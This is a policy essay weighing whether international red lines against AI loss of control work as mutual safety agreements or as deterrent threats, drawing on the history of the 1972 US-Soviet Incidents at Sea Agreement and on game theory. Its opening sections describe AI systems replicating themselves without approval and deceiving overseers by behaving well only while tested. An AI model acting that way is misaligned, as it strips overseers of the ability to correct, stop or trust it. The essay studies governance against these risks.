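# Red lines against losing control of AI: mutual safety agreements or deterrent threats

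## What a loss-of-control red line is, and two ways to read it

In AI policy, a red line is a prohibition on something its supporters consider too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Some red lines limit how people use AI, for example by forbidding them to let it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A loss-of-control red line prohibits behaviour by the AI system itself that would put it beyond human control, chiefly copying itself without permission and deceiving the people who oversee it. Chinese and Western scientists proposed prohibitions of this kind in 2024, and a larger campaign took the idea to the United Nations in 2025.

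Loss-of-control red lines are unusual in diplomacy because no government has an obvious reason to want an AI system that its own engineers cannot switch off. On one view, they resemble the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union, both afraid of accidents, agreed on how their warships and military aircraft would behave near each other. On another view, they are like most red lines in international politics and will hold only if somebody credibly threatens to punish violations.

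### Losing control of an AI system

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. A chatbot that insults a customer acts against its owner's wishes, but this is not loss of control because the owner can take it offline.

Published definitions differ on how severe a loss of control must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it is enough that humans are losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists self-replication and deception among the possible origins of the risk. *The Loss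 of Control Playbook* (2025) searched the literature for a consensus definition that policymakers could apply and found none. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum" of phenomena. Taken literally, it would include a chatbot that bypasses one of its own safety filters.

A treaty could hardly rely on a term as vague as "loss of control", which is a good reason to prohibit particular behaviours instead. Two such behaviours recur in the proposals.

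Autonomous replication means that an AI system makes working copies of itself on other computers without human approval. A present-day AI model is a very large file of numbers together with the software that runs it. A system would replicate if it obtained the file, found machines with enough capacity and started itself there. Switching off the original would then leave the copies running. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that replication is easier to define than a vaguer offence such as "power-seeking" because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

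Deception of overseers means that an AI system misleads its developers, operators or regulators about what it does or can do. For example, it might behave well whenever it detects a test and differently afterwards. Experts at a closed meeting in London in December 2025 said that advanced systems had already behaved this way, according to The Future Society's record of the meeting, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. A government that uses AI to fool a rival's intelligence service is doing something different, because the people in charge of that AI know what it is doing. A state could therefore renounce deception of overseers and keep every tool it has for deceiving adversaries.

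These two prohibitions cover only part of the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it as loss of control both when systems actively undermine human control and when people passively cede it. Rules on replication and deception address active undermining, but they would do little about a ministry that slowly hands its decisions to software that neither copies itself nor deceives people.

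### The prohibitions as drafted

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings, begun in October 2023, between leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. The second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its red line on replication is that no system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes making new systems of similar or greater ability. Three more red lines cover power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. The last, on deception, is that no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross the other four.

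The clauses concern what a system is *able* to do, so a laboratory would break the replication rule by building a system that could copy itself unaided, even if it never did. The deception clause is narrow. A system that misled its developers about the quality of its legal advice would not cross it. Apparently, neither would one that only once hid its ability to copy itself, because the clause uses the word "consistently".

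IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists 25 signatories of the Beijing statement. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, the governance scholar Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and senior figures from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, ByteDance and RealAI. None is affiliated with a large American AI developer, and no government signed. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is some evidence of official interest, but it is well short of a commitment, and the organisers had a reason to report it.

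The Global Call for AI Red Lines is much shorter and has far more signatures. Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley organised it. More than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign's site later listed over 300 individuals and over 90 organisations. Hinton, Bengio and Yao signed again, alongside former presidents such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Staff of American developers also signed, including the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.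 The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but again no government signed.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It leaves the drafting to scientists and diplomats but offers examples in its answers to common questions. One would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Another would prohibit developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing meaningful control of them. None of the examples covers AI that deceives its overseers. The closest concerns AI that passes itself off as human to its users. The Beijing statement therefore remains the text to work from for a deception clause.

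As the campaign's deadline approached, governments had not yet met its goal. A Euronews headline on 24 November 2026 still placed the goal up to a year away: *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### Coercive red lines and mutual safety agreements

A coercive red line is a limit that one state sets for another and backs with a threat to punish violations. A mutual safety agreement is a set of rules that each party follows mainly because it fears the accident the rules prevent, rather than punishment. A rule such as "no AI system shall copy itself without human approval" could serve as either.

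| | Coercive red line | Mutual safety agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | The rival. The state drawing the line need not observe it | Every party, including whoever proposed it |
| What makes it hold | The rival's belief that crossing will cost more than it gains | Each party's fear of the accident, and its confidence that the others are taking the same care |
| What counts as failure | The rival crosses, having judged the threat a bluff or the cost bearable | The accident happens, whether or not anyone intended it |
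| What happens after a breach | The threatening state imposes the cost, or loses credibility | The party concerned warns the others, contains the system and explains; the parties then repair the rules |

The Beijing signatories described their red lines as "an international coordination mechanism", a phrase that fits the mutual safety reading. The campaign behind the Global Call likewise argues that rival governments still share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. This idea has a precedent in nuclear strategy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) traces arms control to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that war is not a zero-sum game, so enemies can find arrangements that leave both better off.

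But neither document relies on goodwill. The Beijing signatories also wanted states to register the largest models and training runs, and wanted access to global markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules, so a country that failed the audit could be punished by losing access. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting later in 2024, proposed that states enforce standards on one another through "incentives and penalty mechanisms". Such penalties don't necessarily make a mutual safety agreement coercive, which is why the definition includes the word "mainly". The agreement is still a mutual one if the parties would mostly go on complying without the penalties.

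*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that an international regime of restraint "likely requires credible deterrence", meaning that states must expect others to detect violations and respond, in extreme cases by disrupting AI development with military force. Leaders might be unwilling to go that far, but the paper replies that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI programmes would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others. This is plausible, but leaders that frightened already have the motive on which a mutual safety agreement depends, so the threat is less necessary among them. It is more useful against a state that does not share their fear. Deterrence also risks military escalation, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, though that paper still treats it as one promising alternative to a race.

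A state that wants a coercive red line has to detect what its rival is doing, have some means of hurting it, and persuade it that the threat is real, but it can keep its own laboratories closed. A state that wants a mutual safety agreement needs definitions that both sides apply in the same way, prompt notice when something goes wrong, and some means of reassuring the other side about its own laboratories. Pursuing both at once may be awkward, because a government that expects sanctions or sabotage when it reports an escaped system has a reason to keep quiet. The hours in which the system could have been contained might then pass before anyone else knows about it.

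American officials have lately talked about notice and reassurance. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent describes talks with China planned for November 2026 as a way to prevent misunderstandings, share methods of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents. He also cautions against illusions about the two countries' differences.

### What a system does and what a state does

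The case for reading these prohibitions as mutual safety rules depends largely on distinguishing limits on states from limits on AI systems. The article on the OECD's site separates unacceptable *uses* of AI, which people choose, from unacceptable *behaviours*, which may result from flaws in a system's design. It compares rules on behaviour to safeguards against reactor meltdowns and mechanical failures in aircraft. It adds that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to irreversible loss of human control.

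A threat works by changing somebody's decision. If an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory one night against the wishes of everyone who works there, no minister made a decision that night that a threat could have changed. Even people who want the system don't want it to escape. Autonomous weapons are different because military powers want them, and the rule would limit what states themselves do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), a conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended with an agreement to continue talks for two more years and no commitment to binding limits. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

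AI systems do not sign treaties, so a prohibition on their behaviour has to be imposed on people. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) observes that the international debate on red lines mostly places the burden on developers, who would have to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability. Governments would have to enforce that requirement, and a threat could deter them from deliberately neglecting to do so. The Singapore Consensus notes that loss of control could also follow from a human decision to release a highly autonomous system. A state may therefore knowingly make loss of control more likely, even if it never chooses that outcome.

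### The objection from advantage

Sceptics' main objection is that a government may dread losing control of AI and still accept some chance of it, for itself and everyone else, to gain a lead over its rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes this problem for two competing powers. An uncoordinated race carries a significant risk of a catastrophe that would severely harm both, but critics hold that each would be too tempted to leave any agreement and pull ahead. The shared danger helps sustain an agreement but may not be enough, because on the paper's analysis an agreement becomes more stable as it removes more of the risk of catastrophe and less stable as the reward for leaving first grows.

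A state could also evade the rule without openly leaving the agreement. Participants at the London meeting that The Future Society documented expected governments and companies to invoke national security and to claim that superficial human oversight satisfied the rule, arguing that winning the race against adversaries such as China was in everyone's interest. A clause that depends on "human approval" looks especially easy to evade, because an official who approves ten thousand copies with one signature has arguably complied.

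The strength of the temptation depends on the states involved. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) emphasizes the capability gap between the leading state and the next, which it puts at about seven months between the United States and China, and how strongly each side believes in the danger. The paper assumes that states willing to negotiate limits would all be convinced that the risk is grave. That assumption is important because the International AI Safety Report found in February 2026 that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how severe it would be, and that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to cause it. A government could read those findings, judge the danger negligible and the prize very large, and sign anyway under pressure. For that government the agreement would be a coercive red line, even if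 every other party complied with it out of fear of losing control of AI.

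## How the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked

Before 1972, American and Soviet crews regularly endangered each other at sea. They steered straight at one another to see who would turn first, bumped hulls, flew low over decks, aimed weapons in mock attacks and shone searchlights at the bridge, where officers steer the ship. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes nearly a decade of this. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain and lawyer, credits the 1972 agreement with ending most of it but opposes a similar one with China. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the aircraft carrier USS *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its whole crew.

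David Winkler, a former US Navy commander, is the leading historian of these encounters, and McKinney's 2019 review of his *Incidents at Sea* summarises how they became so dangerous. In the 1950s the Soviet Union hardly contested the sea, and most of the violence was in the air, where more than a hundred airmen died. Moscow began to take its navy seriously after an American submarine fired a ballistic missile from underwater in July 1960. It first sent out spy trawlers, which crowded American carriers to get a better look at them. The trawlers sometimes collided with warships, but they were unarmed, which limited how far a collision could escalate. By the late 1960s, warships from the two sides were scraping hulls. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, writes in a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Vietnam War also brought the two fleets closer together.

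### From the American proposal to the Moscow summit

The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), a standing instruction to American commanders, dates the invitation to April, after a series of incidents in the Sea of Japan. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives March. Pedrozo dates the best-known Sea of Japan incident, a collision between Soviet warships and the destroyer USS *Walker*, to May 1968, which would be too late to have prompted the invitation on either date. McKinney dates the warship encounters there to 1967, which fits better.

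The Soviet government did not accept until November 1970. The first round of talks opened in Moscow in October 1971, probably around the 11th. FAS gives 1 October, but Moss places the round in the same week as the announcement that President Nixon would visit Moscow, and the documents on that announcement in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIV, Soviet Union* (2006) begin on 12 October. The second round took place in Washington in May 1972.

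Both governments feared an accident, but each also had interests to protect. According to McKinney, the Soviets welcomed the talks apparently because they worried that a young, inexperienced officer might rashly start a superpower confrontation. They also wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and between aircraft. The US Navy refused, probably in part because minimum distances would have limited how close it could get to gather intelligence.

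That autumn Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that he favoured a more formal understanding, provided the American position protected operational and intelligence interests. In the first round the delegations had reached a provisional understanding that covered all the main American objectives, partly because the Soviets had agreed to postpone discussion of encounters between aircraft, which the American delegation had no authority to discuss. John Warner, who led that delegation, expected the Soviets to want something in return. A week after Sonnenfeldt wrote, Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, ordered the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA to study the risks of a second round.

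The negotiation took two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to naval staffs who kept the discussion practical and out of the political limelight. This describes the sessions fairly, although Kissinger's order shows that politicians were watching. The Soviets finally dropped fixed distances in return for a promise that the two sides could revisit them. Warner, by then Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The nuclear arms agreements of the same summit overshadowed it.

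### The rules, the channel and the annual review

Article II required commanders to "observe strictly the letter and spirit" of the international regulations for preventing collisions, which merchant ships also follow. Those regulations do not fully cover ships that follow each other to spy, and according to the US Navy's instruction, no internationally recognised rules existed for encounters between aircraft, or between aircraft and ships. The agreement filled these gaps with rules against specific things crews had been doing. The table draws on Pedrozo, FAS and Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area*.

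| Danger | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ships closing on one another | Remain "well clear to avoid risk of collision" |
| Ships cutting into a fleet, or approaching a carrier as it launches aircraft | Do not hinder the formation, and keep well clear of flight operations and of ships resupplying at sea |
| Spy ships crowding their targets | Stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and do not embarrass or endanger the ship under surveillance |
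| Mock attacks | Do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, or simulate attacks from the air |
| Other harassment | Do not launch objects towards ships, light up their bridges or perform aerobatics above them |
| Surprise | Signal manoeuvres and submarine exercises, and as a rule give three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to ships or aircraft |

The term "well clear" leaves much to the judgement of the officer on the spot. According to a paper from JIIA, a Japanese foreign-policy institute, the agreement relied on the self-control of ship commanders. Russian officials have never liked this vagueness. Moss reports that in 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, then chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained that the agreement still did not specify a distance of approach.

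In 1974 the two navies adopted their own signal code to supplement the international one, so that a captain could tell the other side what he was about to do. He first hoists or transmits a signal group showing that the signals that follow come from this code. If fog hides the flags or a collision is imminent, he can use the radio, on agreed frequencies and with plain call signs such as "U.S. Warship" and "Russian Warship". Clear English is also acceptable.

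After an incident, the two navies communicate directly through their naval attachés, the officers who represent them at their countries' embassies, instead of through diplomats. Under the American instruction, these conversations "are not diplomatic protests", and Washington uses a separate channel for formal protests. A first report must go up the chain of command promptly, with enough detail about positions, speeds and signals for a conversation with the Russian attaché shortly afterwards. Nobody may delay it to collect more evidence.

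A full written report follows within fifteen working days. The instruction recommends video with part of the reporting ship in the foreground for perspective, because close-ups taken for intelligence purposes show little about who was at fault. It requires the same reports when the Russians accuse an American unit. The two delegations then go through the cases and the evidence at an annual review.

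The first review, in May 1973, produced a protocol in which each party promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. The protocol protects merchant vessels and fishing boats but imposes no obligations on their crews. This omission later became important off China.

The agreement restricted almost nothing that the two navies were competing over. It did not limit the size of a fleet, its weapons or where it could sail on the high seas. Spying was still allowed as long as it did not endanger anyone. The agreement covered submarines only while they were on the surface, and it did not apply in the coastal waters over which each state claimed sovereignty. It set no penalty for violations, so a government could still respond by complaining, reciprocating or withdrawing.

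### Evidence that it reduced incidents

Pedrozo writes that two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from a hundred a year to forty. He took these numbers from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral who was calling for a similar agreement with China, and not from navy records. It is somewhat reassuring that Pedrozo, who opposed such an agreement, accepted a supporter's numbers, but second-hand figures from 37 years after the 1972 agreement are a weak basis for precise claims.

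It is also hard to reconcile with another count. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review Incidents at Sea American Confrontations* (2018) reports that Winkler lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. At forty a year, incidents with the Soviet Navy alone would have reached 300 within eight years. Over the 45 years Winkler covers, 300 incidents average about seven a year. Either incidents kept falling after 1974 or the two counts use different thresholds for an incident. Pedrozo's statement that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe behaviour looks too strong by either count.

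It is much clearer that incidents fell after the agreement than how far they fell. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016) describes a substantial drop during the first decade. According to FAS, John Lehman, then Secretary of the Navy, said in 1985 that incidents were much rarer than before the agreement.

Détente, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow in the early 1970s, is the obvious rival explanation. Two governments that were signing arms agreements had less reason to let their captains maneuver dangerously near each other's ships, even without special rules. Détente probably explains the agreement's timing. The Soviets left the American invitation unanswered for more than two years, and McKinney writes that Nixon's planned visit gave the negotiations urgency and legitimacy.

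Good relations are a poorer explanation of what happened later. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. Détente had collapsed by 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, yet Lehman made his remark about fewer incidents in 1985. If good relations alone had reduced the incidents, encounters at sea should have become as bad as they were in the 1960s.

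Other causes are harder to exclude. The end of the American war in Vietnam removed one reason for the fleets to crowd together. The modern collision regulations took effect in 1977 and would have bound both navies anyway. Crews may also have become more professional with experience. None of the counts separates these influences from the effect of the agreement.

According to McKinney, Winkler credits the agreement's durability mostly to the attaché channel and the annual reviews. This is plausible, because a captain who knows his superiors will have to watch the film in a few months has a reason to behave, even if no foreign power can punish him. But McKinney notes that Winkler interviewed nearly every important American participant and used almost no Russian sources. We therefore know much more about why American admirals thought the Soviets complied than about the Soviets' own explanation,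 and the claim that shared fear of accidents held the agreement together is better documented for the American side.

### How the navies handled breaches

The Soviet Navy tested the agreement in the spring of 1980. The US Navy had sent the USS *Harlan County*, a tank landing ship, to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. By the American account, Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times between 11 and 18 April. US Navy officials complained to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

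The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) says that Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it. Relations were already very bad because of Afghanistan, and a postponement would have been an easy way to show displeasure. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand to renegotiate the whole agreement. He also argued that the purpose of the review was to seek redress for violations. The Pentagon took his advice, and the delegation flew to Moscow to discuss the *Harlan County*.

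The Americans showed their displeasure at the invasion by refusing lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their hosts were miffed and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. This complaint suggests that the channel survived because the officers regarded safety at sea as their own professional business, separate from what their governments were doing on land.

Winkler does not record what the Soviets conceded over the *Harlan County*, but Lehman described the general pattern in 1983. When a type of Soviet harassment became regular, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets objected to how American pilots approached bombers flying towards US exercises, and the Americans changed their procedures. The second example matters more for judging whether this was a mutual safety agreement, because the United States accepted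 a restraint on its own pilots.

A harder case came that September, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, flight KAL 007, west of Sakhalin Island, and Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese recovery operations. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth called this a very severe challenge to the agreement. The United States complained by the prescribed method. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later summarised the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets then stopped. The threat of losing an agreement they apparently valued was enough.

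The agreement was much less useful in the Black Sea, where the quarrel was about legal rights. International law gives ships a right of "innocent passage" through another country's coastal waters if they do nothing to harm its security. The Soviet Union held that foreign warships needed permission first. The United States rejected this and had been testing such claims more aggressively since 1979 under its Freedom of Navigation programme. On 12 February 1988 it sent the USS *Yorktown* and the USS *Caron* through waters off Crimea that the Soviets claimed, and two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped them.

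The Soviets were enforcing what they considered their border, and the Americans had come to challenge their right to enforce it. Neither side had misread a signal or misjudged a distance. The 1972 rules did not apply in coastal waters, and a rule about keeping well clear would not have settled who was entitled to be there.

At that summer's annual review, a Soviet admiral complained that the American operations were "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the senior American, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, the two governments issued a joint statement that all warships have the right of innocent passage without giving notice or getting permission. According to McKinney, the two sides also understood, without saying so, that Washington no longer needed to demonstrate the right so provocatively once Moscow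 had acknowledged it. The governments had to settle the legal question separately, but the naval talks helped them do so.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement also became a model for other agreements. In June 1989 the US and Soviet military chiefs signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which their negotiators had based on it. The 1989 agreement covers accidental entry into the other side's territory, hazardous use of lasers, dangerous interference with operations in designated areas and interference with command networks.

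### The agreement after the Cold War

Russia inherited the Soviet Union's obligations, and the two navies kept meeting, though sometimes with gaps of several years. Behaviour worsened after Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea, at one point an estimated 30 feet away, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016). The two countries still reaffirmed the agreement that June. Stars and Stripes, citing the head of the US Navy, reported that they met in Naples, but U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* places the meeting in Moscow on 8 June. The Command's statement is probably right, since it gives an exact date and names the Russian Navy as host.

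In July 2017 the two sides met again at Newport, Rhode Island, to review the agreement and discuss violations, according to Moss. The low passes continued that year, and in November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. In May 2022, three months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Winkler treated the agreement as still in force. He argued that its negotiators had meant it for such a time, when a commander's mistake could look like an act of war.

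Many other pairs of countries have signed agreements on the same pattern. But Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, find evidence that incidents have been growing, and are unsure how well the existing arrangements will cope. They note that coastguards and maritime police, some heavily armed, have not taken part in these dialogues.

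### Why the model did not transfer to China

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It gave the two militaries a forum for discussing safety, whereas the 1972 agreement had also prohibited certain actions by captains.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot ejected and disappeared at sea. The damaged American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days until the US ambassador negotiated their release. Officials discussed the collision at several meetings under the 1998 US-China agreement, including a special one in Guam that September, months after the crew had gone home.

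The governments disagreed about whether the plane should have been there. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls fishing and other resources in its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from its coast. China considers foreign military surveillance in this zone a hostile act that it may forbid, while the United States holds that any country may gather intelligence there without asking. A study from the National Defense University in Washington describes Chinese harassment of American ships and aircraft as an attempt to change US behaviour by making surveillance more burdensome and risky.

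If that is right, the danger helped Beijing apply pressure, and the two sides lacked the shared fear that motivates a mutual safety agreement. The Soviets had harassed American ships too, but their navy operated globally and wanted to sail and spy near other countries' coasts, so they had more than China to gain from rules that protected everyone's freedom to do so.

In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship. Two cargo ships tried to snag the cable it was towing, then blocked its path and forced it to make an emergency stop. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) judged the 1998 US-Chinese agreement inadequate for such a dispute and expressed hope that the episode would lead to an agreement like the 1972 one.

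Pedrozo, who had worked on the 1998 negotiations, thought this a serious mistake. Some of his reasons now look weak. He argued in 2012 that an agreement would flatter the Chinese navy, which had no aircraft carriers while America had eleven. But in 2023 Anthony and colleagues cited predictions that China's navy would be the world's second most capable within a decade. Pedrozo also argued that the ordinary rules of the road were enough. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, had said the same when an interviewer asked about an agreement with China: "We have one. It is called the rules of the road." Yet the US Navy acknowledges in its own instruction that those rules do not fully cover surveillance, which is what the two countries were arguing about.

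His complaint that China breaks its promises is more serious. He lists several broken promises, including one made in 2001 to notify Japan before conducting research in Japanese waters. Still, a record of dangerous behaviour cannot by itself rule out a safety agreement. By his own account, the Soviet record in the 1960s was worse, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 agreement.

Two of Pedrozo's objections are harder to answer. The 1972 agreement binds armed forces, but between 2005 and 2009 most of the Chinese harassment came from civilian fisheries and oceanography agencies, and later from cargo ships and trawlers acting for the government. Jones (2019), a US naval officer who wants to remodel the 1998 agreement on the 1972 one, proposes that the governments sign it instead of the militaries. That might bring in the civilian agencies. Pedrozo doubts that it would have stopped the trawlers,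 and a state that uses fishing boats in place of warships can comply with the letter of a naval agreement while the danger continues.

Pedrozo's other strong objection is that the Americans and Chinese disagree about the law on freedom of navigation, which the Americans and Soviets mostly agreed on. He expected Beijing to use any negotiation to demand minimum distances from its coast, as a first step towards ending American surveillance in the zone. The Soviets had also asked for minimum distances, but between ships and aircraft.

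Since 2014 the two countries have relied on looser agreements. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which many Pacific navies accepted that year, is not binding. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* reports that a Chinese officer said at the time that the code would not influence the disputes in the South and East China Seas. Washington and Beijing also added memoranda on encounters between their forces, one of which provides for an annual assessment of incidents under the 1998 agreement. MarineLink (2015) described these protocols as mostly non-binding, with exceptions and passages that the two sides interpret differently.

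Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* argues for turning the memoranda into a binding agreement because the negotiation would force both sides to confront those differences. McKinney instead suggests a compromise based on the 1989 bargain, which he considers realistic. China could explicitly accept the American right of passage, and the United States could quietly exercise it less provocatively. But China would have to concede the point over which its ships have been harassing American ones.

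## When an agreement holds without a threat

An agreement between rivals can hold without threats if each side is better off keeping it, at least while the other does too. Cold War strategists, notably Schelling and Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), built a theory of arms control on this possibility. *The Future of Arms Control* describes military cooperation between potential enemies as an extension of ordinary strategy and doubts that it necessarily reduces armaments. The 1972 agreement fits this description because it made encounters safer without removing any ships.

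But two governments may both fear a disaster and still cause it, either because they distrust each other or because each gains something by taking risks. These two problems need different remedies.

### Two states and one risk

Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to refrain from some dangerous activity or run the risk. The table shows one state's payoff in each case, and the other state faces the same payoffs. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

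| | The other state refrains | The other state runs the risk |
|---|---|---|
| This state refrains | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| This state runs the risk | T = 3 | P = 1 |

R, the reward, is the payoff to each state when both refrain. T, the temptation, is the payoff for running the risk while the other state refrains. S, the sucker's payoff, is the payoff for refraining while the other state runs the risk. P, the punishment, is the payoff to each state when both run the risk. That name is misleading here because P reflects the danger the two states have created, not a penalty that anyone imposes.

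These payoffs make this an assurance game, in which each state prefers to refrain if the other does (4 against 3) but not if the other doesn't (0 against 1). *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains this kind of game with Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Every hunter prefers his share of the stag to a rabbit, but if he suspects that another will chase a rabbit, he had better catch one himself.

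How much trust does a state need before it refrains? Let p be the probability, in its own estimate, that the other will refrain. By refraining it can expect 4p, since it gets nothing if the other runs the risk. By running the risk it can expect 3p + (1 − p), which is 1 + 2p. The two are equal when p is one half. In general, refraining pays if

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is what a state loses by refraining when the other state does not, and R − T is what it loses by running the risk when the other state refrains. The formula applies as long as both differences are positive.

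Below the threshold, an agreement can fail even when both governments want it. A cautious government might compare only the worst cases, which are 0 if it refrains and 1 if it runs the risk. Stein (1990), in *Why Nations Cooperate*, notes that two governments reasoning this way reach an outcome neither wants. He does not consider this a serious obstacle, because he expects both to choose the better outcome as long as each knows what the other prefers. A treaty then only has to reassure them. His example is extradition, where some states accept informal promises of reciprocity and others insist on a treaty because they worry about political limits on the other side.

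Jervis is more pessimistic, and his reasons seem strong. Even hunters who all want the stag may suspect that one of them has misunderstood the plan, will chase a rabbit instead, or distrusts another hunter, and voicing the suspicion makes the distrust worse. Among states, leaders also cannot bind their successors, and the weapons one state buys for protection frighten its neighbours.

Officials may also fail to notice that mutual restraint is possible. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but did not consider what would happen if neither did. He concluded that building was, on balance, better for Britain.

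### Changing one number at a time

Raising T, the payoff for running the risk alone, from 3 to 3.5 raises the trust required from one half to two thirds. At 3.9 it is about nine tenths. At 5, no level of trust is enough, because running the risk is better by one point whatever the other state does (5 instead of 4 if the other refrains, 1 instead of 0 if it does not). This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states run the risk and get 1, although each would get 4 if both refrained.

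Suppose instead that T is back at 3 and S, the payoff for refraining alone, rises from 0 to 1.5. Refraining is now best whatever the other state does, so trust is irrelevant. A navy, for example, maintains its boilers even if its rivals neglect theirs, because an explosion would kill its own sailors. Stein sees no need for an agreement in such cases, and Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, calls them harmony to distinguish them from cooperation.

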